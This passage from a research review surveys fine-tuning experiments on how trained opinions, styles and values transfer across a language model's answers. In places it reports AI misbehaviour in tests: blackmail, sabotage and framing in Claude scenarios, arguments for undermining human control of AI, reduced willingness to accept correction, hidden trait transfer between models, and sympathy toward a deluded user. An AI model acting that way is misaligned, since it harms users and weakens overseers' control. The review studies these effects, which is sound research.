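| Format of the training sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
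|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's reported thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The sentences had the strongest effect when they were presented as the model's own replies, but even in the worksheet they had more than half that effect. If the charity trained its model on quotations from campaigners, it could expect a weaker effect than from first-person replies, but probably not a negligible one.

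Hostile opinions had no measurable effect when a model was trained to paraphrase them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had GPT-4.1 nano faithfully paraphrase sentences that disparage dolphins, then trained a copy of the model on 10,000 of these paraphrases. The copy named the dolphin as its favourite animal in 34.4% of answers, not significantly different from 31.8% before training. Each training prompt contained the hostile sentence and asked for a paraphrase, so the model could learn to produce the right reply without changing its own preferences.

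### Different reasons for the same advice

The closest test of whether the reasons matter keeps the recommendations the same and changes their justification. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, had GPT-4.1 write two versions of answers to 500 everyday questions that involve animals. One version appeals to the animals' possible suffering, and the other makes the same recommendations for practical reasons such as cost or cleanliness. For example, both versions advise moving a harmless spider out of the house, one because the spider may have experiences that matter morally and the other because moving it avoids a mess.

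The researchers trained some copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 2,500 answers that gave moral reasons and others on 2,500 answers that gave practical reasons. GPT-4.1 then scored the copies' replies to 200 new prompts from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare. The copies trained on moral reasons scored higher than both the starting model and the copies trained on practical reasons.

The recommendations alone therefore did not produce the same concern for animals. But the score measures the concern a reply expresses, so a model that always advised sparing spiders solely to avoid cleaning the wall would still score low. The test also provides little evidence about moral questions far from animal welfare. On coding and science prompts, where animal welfare was irrelevant, the trained model answered normally.

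In a larger experiment at Anthropic, explanations improved a model's conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an unethical way of reaching its goal. In tests where the model could commit blackmail or sabotage, or frame someone for a crime, this training reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts under instructions that made the assistant more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, but training on the new one reduced misconduct to about 3%.

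A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, worked equally well. Training on advice to others therefore changed the model's own conduct. The result depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons they give.

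Adding text to the training examples can also change a model's answers even when the text is irrelevant. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B on maths solutions that put the final answer in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. It boxed 94.5% when every training solution opened with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer. But it also boxed 62.5% when the opening sentence only described the problem as one of a larger set, and the researchers have no explanation for this. A study that compares bare conclusions with conclusions supported by reasons would therefore need a third training set, with irrelevant sentences of similar length in place of the reasons.

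No study has fine-tuned models on the same disputed conclusion with and without supporting reasons, then tested them on other subjects. The closest comparison, made earlier, is between Terry's bare team names and Graham and colleagues' reasoned answers about music, but those experiments also differed in subject, model and style of answer.

### A style without an opinion

To test the effect of style alone, a researcher had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-4o-mini also rated almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. The researcher trained GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts and gave it the Political Compass Test ten times. Its answers had become significantly more authoritarian. A copy trained on an equal mix of rewritten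 and original excerpts shifted the same way, but less.

The mixture helps test whether style matters, because Kamal and colleagues found that even training on film reviews or mathematics can move scores on this test. If any training on the essay had the same effect, the mixture, which left half of the text unaltered, should have shifted scores as much as the fully restyled text. It shifted them less, which suggests that the Trump-like style contributed.

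But this style belongs to one very recognisable politician, and pretraining data contains a great deal about his views. The experiment is closer to training a model to imitate a known person than to making its prose more or less formal. The researcher also speculates that assistants lean left because developers reward a style of writing that models associate with left-wing views. The experiment shows that training on a style can change a model's political answers, but it doesn't test whether this explains why assistants lean left.

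The rewriting may also have changed more than the style. GPT-4o-mini rated the excerpts on a left-right scale, but the trained model shifted on the libertarian-authoritarian axis. The ratings could therefore have missed praise of strength or contempt for opponents that the rewriting added.

Language models told to change only the tone of a text often change its position too. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model rewrote informal advice under an instruction to keep the verdict and stance and change only the register. Only 36.5% of the rewritten answers kept the original type of adviser, and 38% of the "Stoic" answers became "Healer" answers. An experiment on tone therefore needs a check that the rewritten text still takes the same position.

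Word choice in a question can affect a model's stance without any fine-tuning. *Framing the Narrative* replaced one side's term for an issue with the other side's, keeping the substance of the question the same, and the models' answers moved toward the side whose term was used. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger effect. If fine-tuning works similarly, an article's word choice could carry part of its position, but less than its assumptions do.

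### Hidden signals in machine-written text

Another objection, from a reader of the Trump experiment, is that GPT-4.1 might have picked up a trait through subliminal learning from the training text, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. In the standard experiment, a teacher model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers then names owls as its favourite animal more often. Similarly, telling GPT-4o-mini to write like Trump could have left traces in its choice of words that no human reader would notice.

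Gisler and colleagues show that a teacher model can pass on a preference through ordinary prose about unrelated subjects. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal while it paraphrased sentences on other topics, and they discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal. Student models trained on the rest chose the teacher's favored animal more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction, by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. Effects for three other animals were small or not significant. Training on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of attacks on dolphins still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points.

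Other results make it less likely that the objection explains the whole shift. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer through numbers disappeared under full fine-tuning and usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, a Qwen model trained with a system prompt that named it ChatGPT chose wolves in 97.9% of answers with the same prompt and in 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. But this study used numbers rather than prose, and the result may not apply to models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, such as GPT-4.1.

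The same reader suggested repeating the experiment with a student from another model family, such as Qwen. Hidden signals usually transfer less well between families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to parts of the signal specific to the teacher's internal workings. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few per cent.

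However, a Qwen student might fail to become more authoritarian because it has weaker associations with Trump's style. Hidden signals could still be responsible if it did become more authoritarian, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites earlier work in which traits passed between model families through natural language.

A better control would separate the role from the style. Researchers would tell one copy of GPT-4o-mini to think like Trump but write plain, faithful paraphrases of Wallace, and a second copy would write the same kind of paraphrases without the role. If GPT-4.1 became more authoritarian only after training on the first set, the cause would be hidden signals. If neither set had any effect, the visible style would be the more likely cause. People could also write the Trump-like text, which would remove the teacher model. The original experiment had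 none of these controls.

The economics results are less open to this objection. Graham and colleagues used Claude Opus 4, from a different model family, to write the answers, partly to avoid subliminal learning. Claude wrote all the versions of each answer in a single call, so a hidden trait is less likely to appear in only one of them. The best evidence is that human-written text from think tanks also shifted GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects.

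### The same content in a different tone

Graham and colleagues also compared tones directly by rephrasing the economics answers in the friendly style of an ordinary chatbot while keeping their structure and content. Training on these versions still moved answers on other subjects in the same directions as training on the academic versions did, but by less. They found the same result with the music answers.

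On the questions about physical directions, however, the chatbot-style versions shifted GPT-4.1's choices about as much as the academic ones had.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 already writes like a chatbot, so the rephrased answers were less likely to make it take on a different character. De la Fuente and Conmy found something similar when they varied which model wrote the moral reasons. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 gave Qwen3.5-4B a stronger concern for animals than Qwen's own rewrites of the same answers did, but they also reduced its accuracy on difficult science questions more. Training on text in a model's usual voice may therefore limit side effects but also weaken the intended change.

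In the food-safety experiment, tone had an effect even though the text expressed no opinion. Graham and colleagues wrote accurate advice in a plain style, then rewrote it in the voice of a polished wellness magazine, with talk of "clean" and "contaminated" food. On health questions, the wellness version caused the 0.48 shift toward credulity mentioned earlier. The plain version moved GPT-4.1 by 0.05 toward the scientific end of the scale, and a third set, with false advice, moved it by 0.88 toward the credulous end.

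The shift on neutral questions suggests that much of the change was in tone. The wellness version's largest shift, 0.53, also suggests this because it was on architecture, where credulity is hard to define.

Replies to people with dangerous delusions are better evidence of a change in substance. Graham and colleagues scored how firmly the model corrected such users, and its average score fell from 0.74 before fine-tuning to 0.58 after training on the wellness version. When a user blamed intrusive thoughts on a new 5G tower, the original model corrected the mistake. The trained model sympathised and called the user's wish to take decisive action understandable. Fine-tuning in general may explain part of the fall, since training GPT-4.1 on even balanced economics answers raised its scores for extreme views. But whatever the cause, such a reply gives less help to a user in danger, and checking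 the facts in the training text would not have revealed the problem.

A set of advertisements for food supplements had almost the same effect, averaging 0.59. Research supported each claim, but the advertisements emphasised the facts that would help sell the product and ended by urging the reader to buy it. They combined a confident tone, selective evidence and an attempt to persuade, so the result can't show which of these weakened the model's corrections.

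### A position or a practice

A model trained on persuasive writing might learn to hold the writer's position or learn to argue. To test this, Chang, Ho and colleagues (*Emergent Persuasion*, 2025) took a collection of arguments for 56 uncontroversial claims, removed the deceptive arguments and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining 1,014. A simulated user then expressed doubt about a claim, and a judge model recorded whether the reply contained an attempt to persuade the user to accept it. The prompt did not ask the model to persuade anyone.

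| Type of claim | Attempts before training (%) | Attempts after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 59 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 72 |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25 | 33 |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0 | 4 |
| Controversial issues | 78 | 77 |

The trained model also argued more often for harmless factual claims, so the increase covered both true claims and false ones, including conspiracy theories unlike anything in its training data. The flat result on controversial issues may hide a change, because Chang and colleagues counted only arguments for a claim and so missed any increase in arguments against it. They noticed that the trained model often took a definite side, for or against, where the starting model had presented several views.

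The researchers didn't count how often the model took each side, and in all four examples they print, the model argues for the claim and against the user. It may have learned a habit of arguing rather than a position. Since every training example presented a claim and then an argument for it, the habit may be to defend whatever claim is under discussion, but it may also be to contradict the user.

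By contrast, training on the replies of an "evil" character raised the model's attempts to persuade users of conspiracy theories from 23% to 70%, but lowered its attempts to persuade them of harmless facts from 91% to 6%. The model had learned which claims to support as well as how to argue for them.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured how a model's persuasive training affects people. They first trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it on arguments from the collection that Chang and colleagues used. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and gave their opinions before and after.

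Texts from the model with persuasive training changed readers' attitudes by 0.178 points on average, compared with 0.103 for the model trained only on conspiracy text, a modest difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, had almost no additional effect.

Dalmiere and colleagues conclude that persuasiveness is a trainable property "orthogonal" to a model's ideological biases, so that one can change without the other. Their data don't establish this, because they measured readers' attitudes but didn't measure the model's own stance before and after each training stage. They also had no model trained only for persuasion. The training prompt asked for a more persuasive version of the user's text, so the user supplied the position and the model only had to learn to argue for it.

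The evidence so far suggests that training on persuasive text can give a model a habit of arguing without giving it a particular position. But the claims in both studies covered many subjects and had no common position for the models to learn. The charity's articles would all support the same cause, so training on them could give the model both a stance on cages and a habit of arguing with users who only wanted information.

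## Whether transfer reaches other moral questions and the model's refusals

The animal charity would want to know whether a model that has learned to oppose cages also gives different advice about treating people, and whether it would still help a farmer plan a broiler shed. Graham and colleagues' scores for moral reasoning can't be used to settle either question, because they place moral answers on a left-right scale. A few experiments test ethics more directly, using models trained on concern for animals, religious teaching, moral theories or single values such as honesty.

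### Training on concern for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B on sets of roughly 2,500 to 5,400 documents that favour concern for animals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the documents from a template. For each one, a program picked an institution, a field such as farming or health care, a type of document and a line of argument from prepared lists. The documents described invented research in which attention to animal welfare led to better results, but never told the reader to care about animals. One was a memo to a city planning commission, with made-up figures on how a park in Singapore protected foxes and pollinators and raised nearby crop yields.

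For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on question-and-answer pairs about animals. In one, the user asks whether yaks on organic farms are more likely to suffer brutal treatment because nobody inspects the farms, and the assistant agrees that they can be.

The researchers then gave each copy a 26-question test called Animal Norms In Moral Assessment 30 times. Some questions are explicitly about animals, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. In others, the model has to notice that animals are affected, as when a farmer asks about timing and equipment for spraying 1,200 acres of corn. A judge model passes or fails each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, including whether it considers the animals' interests, offers less harmful alternatives and admits uncertainty. The score is the average over the criteria.

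The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. Some of this gap comes from differences other than the format of the training text. The document copy learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million versus 0.19 million). The assistant's replies in the question-and-answer set were also short, averaging 74 tokens, and a model that has learned to answer briefly has less room to mention the considerations needed to pass. Leading questions like the one about yaks explain less of the gap. When the researchers reworded them neutrally, the document copy still scored 7 points higher.

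The judge is another weak point, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers, and nobody had compared its marks with human experts'. In a side experiment, three models each wrote 1,000 documents from the same template. Training on Gemini's documents gave a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini wrote better training data because its makers optimised it to follow a broad range of instructions, but a judge that gave higher marks to prose like its own would also produce this ranking.

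### From animals to humans

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared the animal documents with a control set on urban density, which they produced in the same way. They chose urban density because support for it, like support for animal welfare, is associated with the political left, so a general leftward shift should affect both copies of the model. The study's most important result for transfer is that the copy trained on animal documents showed more compassion for humans than the urban density copy (p = 0.007), although the researchers say the animal documents never mentioned humans. The difference remained after further instruction tuning (p = 0.009).

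Even taken at face value, this result shows transfer only between closely related moral questions, because an objection based on a hen's suffering applies equally to a person's. It would be little evidence about whether the model's answers on promises or lies also change.

The human test was also very small. The paper describes it as having 15 questions, but the categories it lists add up to 20, and only five concern compassion for humans. The rest cover power-seeking, offers to trade compassion for other abilities, and control questions. In one question, a user wants a homeless person to stop asking for money outside the office. In another, a parent thinks a transgender daughter is going through a phase. A reply earns the point by treating her identity with respect. American political parties disagree about that, so the question measures political stance as well as compassion. The urban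 density control removes this problem only if both sets of documents shift the model equally far to the left.

A more serious doubt is that the model may have learned to mention welfare in general, without extending anything from animals to people. Brazilek and Tidmarsh deliberately repeated phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" in the documents, and humans are sentient beings. One sample document, a news story about technology companies adopting "welfare-conscious" AI development, doesn't mention animals, and most readers would assume that "welfare" included human welfare. Documents that named only hens, foxes and fish, and avoided the general terms, would be a better test.

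Differences in fluency might also have affected the scores. Some of the models had so little practice at answering questions that their replies drifted into gibberish. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that this happened equally often in both copies, but acknowledge that the two document sets may have improved question-answering by different amounts.

Finally, they made many comparisons without adjusting for how many they made. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so a p-value of 0.007 would be significant with at most seven comparisons. The result is a promising sign that concern for animals carries over to people, but it needs a larger test and stricter documents.

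Training on the animal documents may have affected more than compassion. On the human test, the trained copy was more reluctant to trade compassion for capabilities, or the reverse, and it deferred less to users. The researchers suggest that it had become less willing to accept correction, but its score on a standard benchmark of that trait only rose from 0.365 to 0.367. Its scores for power-seeking and resistance to harmful requests did not change significantly either.

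### Compassion as a trait of AI assistants

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also tested whether connecting a value with the assistant helps. They generated two sets of 5,400 documents. One set repeatedly claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest develop empathy for non-human entities. The other argued for welfare, and the researchers removed any document in it that mentioned AI. Models trained on the AI-linked set scored noticeably higher on the animal test.

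This fits Hao and Ho's finding that a model readily acts on what it has learned about itself. But if the model had associated compassion with being a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, a system prompt describing it as one should have strengthened the effect. Such a prompt raised the scores only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The AI-linked documents also claimed that AI systems consistently recommend welfare-conscious solutions, which is close to a description of the answers that score well on the test. The model may have learned how an AI system is expected to answer such questions without becoming more concerned about animals in other contexts.

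### Whether the change survives further training

Developers usually keep training a model after teaching it one value. To imitate this later training, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained their two pro-animal copies on ordinary instructions and replies unrelated to animals. The table shows the copies' scores on the animal test.

| Ordinary examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
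|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage disappeared both because the document copy lost some of the effect of its training and because the other copy improved. The document copy's score fell 29 points over the first 2,500 examples and then recovered slightly. The gap closed during the second 2,500, when the other copy gained 10 points. Ordinary replies about unrelated subjects can therefore raise a model's score for concern about animals, probably by teaching it to give fuller answers. Ordinary instruction tuning alone also raised the untrained base model's score, from 10% to between 17% and 20%.

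The comparison with the urban density control is a fairer measure of what lasts. After further training on 5,000 ordinary examples, the copy trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control copy 44.8% (p ≈ 0.001). Some of the shift toward concern for animals therefore lasted, even though the documents no longer had an advantage over questions and answers about the same subject. The type of later training also mattered in the experiment with AI-linked documents, where ordinary instruction tuning greatly reduced the scores but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful replies did not.

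Two AI companies have tested whether the effects of such training last in larger models, with opposite results. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, they trained a smaller Claude model on constitutional documents and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. Afterwards, the model still did better than a copy that had not been trained on the documents.

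OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a largely negative result. The researchers used three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose well, another on 230,000 in which AI systems choose badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

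On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the copy trained on good examples scored highest and the copy trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. On more distant tests of conversation and independent work, these two copies showed no consistent difference. The copy trained on bad examples scored better than the one trained on good examples on a test of concern for human well-being across 12 fields, including health, law and engineering.

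In conversation, both of these copies behaved at least as well as the copy trained on no such documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on any documents about the subject made it more prominent to the model. On the distant tests, then, the topic of the documents had more effect than how the AI systems in them behaved.

Later training may explain why the companies' results differ. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of conduct its documents described, whereas OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's explained principles and described a character's reasons, while OpenAI's mainly showed AI systems making a choice in a fictional scenario. An experiment that varied only the documents or only the later training could show which difference matters.

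### From moral statements to refusals

A model can condemn something in conversation and still help a user do it. In 2025, a researcher tested whether training a model to voice a moral outlook also makes it refuse requests that conflict with that outlook. The researcher started with a 12-billion-parameter base model from the company Mistral, because finished assistants have already learned to refuse many requests. Requests about murder or bomb-making would have been poor tests because pretraining text now includes many conversations in which chatbots refuse them, so a model could copy those refusals without learning any moral view from the fine-tuning.

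The researcher chose Catholic teaching instead and trained the model on 6,000 questions and answers. Of these, 45% were ordinary exchanges about subjects such as geography and mathematics. Another 45% gave a Catholic's answers to questions about doctrine, morals and matters of taste, such as which 13th-century thinker is underrated. None of these answers were refusals. The last 10% were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as an unclear question or a need for live information, and they never mentioned right or wrong.

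The trained model refused about 80% of some 40 requests that conflict with Catholic teaching. It refused only 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated, and at least one of those was about communism, which the Catholic Church opposes, so refusing it made sense. So the model had not simply learned to refuse more often.

When the researcher left out the non-moral refusals, the model refused only about 17% of the objectionable requests and gave a partial or evasive answer to another 17%. Sometimes it endorsed Catholic standards and then supplied the information anyway. With 40 requests, chance might move the 80% figure by about 12 points either way, far too little to explain the difference. The researcher suggests that a speaker who tries to answer every question, however garbled, is unusually compliant and so unlikely to object on moral grounds either. A few examples of refusing for any reason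 make a less compliant speaker more plausible.

The experiment does not show how much of the 80% came from the Catholic answers, because a model trained only on the ordinary exchanges and the non-moral refusals might also decline some of the requests. The model could also have been imitating a familiar character, since pretraining text contains many Catholics who decline to do things their church forbids.

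An invented religion largely avoids both problems. The researcher made up Gramenism, whose followers worship a god of grass and consider monoculture evil. They may not eat bread made from a single grain, and they abhor lawns of a single species. No text written before the experiment could show a Gramenist refusing anything, and an ordinary model has no moral reason to withhold a bread recipe. After training on about 12,000 examples mixed in the same proportions, the model refused about 60% of requests that conflict with Gramenist rules. In some of the other cases, it had not learned the religion correctly. For example, when asked for a single-grain bread recipe, it provided one and said that Gramenists love such bread.

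The model therefore refused requests because of rules that it had previously only stated. It could have relied, though, on a general pattern in its pretraining data, that believers don't help others break the rules of their faith. A judge model counted the refusals, and the researcher considers the Gramenist results preliminary. All the requests concerned subjects on which the religions have rules, so the experiments show transfer from statements to conduct but don't show transfer from one moral question to another.

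This makes it more likely that a model the charity trained to condemn factory farming would refuse to help plan a shed for 50,000 broilers. The charity would probably start with a finished assistant, which can already refuse requests. But the moral personhood model was also a finished assistant, and its behavior hardly changed in workplace scenarios, where the moral question was less obvious than in the Catholic and Gramenist requests.

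Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements in conduct can also be limited to situations like those in the training examples. Training Claude on scenarios that resembled their tests for blackmail and sabotage did not reduce misconduct on a separate, broader audit, but training it to advise users about their own dilemmas did.

### Training on a moral theory

Moral theories are useful for studying distant transfer because they are meant to apply to every subject. Researchers could train a model on utilitarian writing about medicine and test it on dilemmas about war or friendship. No published study appears to have done this with utilitarian, deontological or religious text, though two experiments come close.

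In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately on three moral theories. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one with the best outcome. Under deontology, it is the one that respects duties and prohibitions, and under virtue ethics, the one a person of good character would choose. Each dilemma offers two options, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which one is right under each theory. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude judged killing him to be right under utilitarianism and forbidden under the other two theories.

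An and Du started with 680 dilemmas and selected 171 on which the theories disagreed. They trained the model on 119 and tested it on 50 others. The model got 3 points for choosing the option that fits the theory, lost 1 for choosing the other option and lost 3 for an unclear decision. It could get up to 2 more points for using the theory's typical vocabulary.

An and Du converted the model's choices into three scores that add up to 1. The conversion magnifies the gaps between the moral theories, so the scores are not the percentages of choices that fit each one. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 after utilitarian training, and the deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657 after deontological training. The virtue ethics score started highest, at 0.586, and training did not raise it. An and Du also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training.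 The deontological model reached its best score halfway through training, and its score then fell.

The utilitarian model clearly learned something that applied to new dilemmas, but it may not have learned utilitarianism. The first option fits deontology in 75% of the dilemmas and utilitarianism in 59%, so where the two theories disagree, the utilitarian choice is more often the second option. A model could do well on those dilemmas by favouring the second option or whichever act breaks a common rule. The test dilemmas also came from the same collection as the training ones and had the same form, so success on them is weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of moral question.

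Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested questions further removed from the training data. They trained two copies of GPT-4o on economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate with or betray the other. One copy learned to maximise its own payoff, while the other learned to balance its payoff against a rule inspired by Kant, based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

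The researchers then asked both copies about self-driving cars that must choose whom to save in an accident. Both said the car should save the larger number of people. But the self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be at risk, while the Kantian copy gave the same answer whoever was in the car. Training on games about money had therefore changed an answer about life and death, but only where the user's own interests were involved. The two sets of training examples also differed in how they treated those interests.

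The copies also behaved differently when Lu and colleagues had them set prices in a simulated market with two sellers. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested copy charged the price that economic theory predicts for competing sellers, and the Kantian copy charged significantly less. When the prompt hinted at collusion, both raised their prices, but the Kantian copy raised them less. This is good evidence that a general attitude to self-interest can carry over from one setting to another, but it is not evidence that training on one moral issue changes a model's position on a separate one.

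Tests with only a few moral questions also need several wordings of each. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) re-examined a finding that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers than a reasoning model to the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. He found that GPT-4o had often refused to answer because the question began "Should I". When he asked whether the act was morally permissible, all four models he tested gave mostly utilitarian answers. If researchers count refusals as rejections of utilitarianism, fine-tuning that only makes a model more or less willing to answer could look like a change in its moral views.

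### Which values change together

Other researchers have trained models on a single value, such as honesty or empathy, and measured the effect on many other values. These values describe how an assistant replies more than what position it takes on disputed questions, but the experiments cover far more combinations of trained and measured values than the studies of animals or religion do.

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 15 values. They took existing pairs of replies, used a language model to label the values in each reply, and trained the eight models to prefer the reply that expressed the chosen value. Training on one value also led the models to express related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer when users made dangerous requests, which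 suggests that refusals can change without any training on a moral rule. Training on any of the 15 values, including deception and violence, made the models more likely to validate and flatter the user.

The training pairs leave some doubt about the cause. They came from four collections, two of which other researchers had built partly to teach harmless behaviour, so some of the preferred replies may have been refusals. The labels were also uneven, with human annotators confirming them in 99% of sampled replies for violence but only 38% for empathy, perhaps because people expect any assistant to sound empathetic and don't notice when it does.

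Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, asked whether it is possible to predict which values will change together. They drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, with 49 values in the main comparison. They then tested each copy on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model acted on a value in a share *a* of the relevant scenarios before training and *a′* afterwards, the transfer score was:

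- (*a′* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*) if the share rose
- (*a′* − *a*) ÷ *a* if it fell

If training on fairness raised the share of honest choices from 60% to 70%, the score would be +0.25, because the increase is a quarter of the remaining gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 45% would score −0.25.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted transfer between them. Its rank correlation with the transfer scores was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. The range of values may have been too narrow for descriptions to help much, since all 66 came from one account of good conduct. Even so, the result gives the charity reason to doubt that training on hens would affect answers about mice more than answers about promises simply because hens and mice are closer in meaning. Liu and colleagues predicted transfer much better, with a correlation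 of 0.45, by comparing the model's internal activity when it applied each value.

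## What inside the model links one issue to another

Liu and colleagues' result suggests that the links between values lie partly inside the model. There are three main explanations for these links. The co-occurrence explanation is that people who oppose cages also tend to write in favour of a carbon tax, so the model learns to associate the two opinions during pretraining, and training it on one also shifts the other. The persona explanation is that the model infers what kind of speaker would have written the training text and answers other questions as that speaker would. The shared-unit explanation is that the same internal parts help to produce answers on several issues, so changing them for one issue also changes the answers on the others.

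All three could be true, because a model can learn what sort of person opposes cages only from text in which opinions occur together, and it has to store what it learned somewhere. The disagreement is about whether the model links pairs of opinions separately or infers a single speaker and bases its other answers on that speaker. If it infers a speaker, changing who seems to be talking should change the transfer between issues even when the opinion stays the same, and blocking one internal signal should stop the transfer on every issue.

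### Opinions that people hold together

Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested the co-occurrence explanation against a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements as true or false on a six-point scale. An earlier statistical analysis had sorted the statements into nine groups based on which answers tended to go together. One group covers ghosts, astrology and alien visits, and another covers partisan claims about gun laws, global warming and unions.

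The researchers asked language models to play each respondent, told them one of that person's opinions, and compared their other answers with the person's own. With only demographic details, GPT-3.5 was off by an average of 1.70 points. An opinion from the same group reduced the error to 1.34, while an opinion from a different group left it at 1.67. Three other models showed the same pattern.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the respondents' answers to a single statement and tested it on related ones.

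| Information given to GPT-3.5 | Error on supernatural claims | Error on partisan claims |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 2.58 | 1.41 |
| Also trained on a statement from another group | 2.31 | 1.35 |
| Also trained on a statement from the same group | 1.29 | 1.25 |

Training on one supernatural claim greatly reduced the model's error on the others, but training on one partisan claim reduced error on other partisan claims only a little. If co-occurrence alone explained the wide political shifts in other studies, the partisan effect should have been larger. The experiment does not directly test those shifts, though, because its training data contained equal numbers of all six replies and so favored no side. The error on supernatural claims could also have fallen partly because the model's answers, which had firmly rejected ghosts, became less certain.

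Co-occurrence can link words as well as opinions. As described earlier, GPT-4.1 chose "right" and "clockwise" more often after training on right-leaning economics. A conservative speaker has no particular reason to stir a pot clockwise, so an inferred persona explains this result poorly.

### Signs of an inferred speaker

Some of the strangest answers that Graham and colleagues collected suggest a particular kind of speaker. Their model trained on false food-safety advice agreed with almost any claim framed as a challenge to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right. Its average extremity score rose from about 0.1 to 0.63 on far-right prompts and 0.60 on far-left ones. It also encouraged a user who described a guaranteed 400% return on a cryptocurrency. A distrustful, anti-establishment character fits these answers better than a position on a left-right scale does. However, the model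 also scored 16 percentage points lower on a mathematics test after training, so general damage may explain part of the change. The model trained on supplement advertisements criticised landlords and then invited the user to join a housing reading group, much as its training texts ended by inviting the reader to buy.

One result fits the persona explanation less well. When GPT-4.1's prompt described a market-minded economist and told it to be that person, its tone changed a lot, but its political positions changed less coherently than after a few example answers. If fine-tuning worked by making the model infer this economist, the description should have worked at least as well. However, the fine-tuned model may have inferred someone else, such as a conservative who writes about economics.

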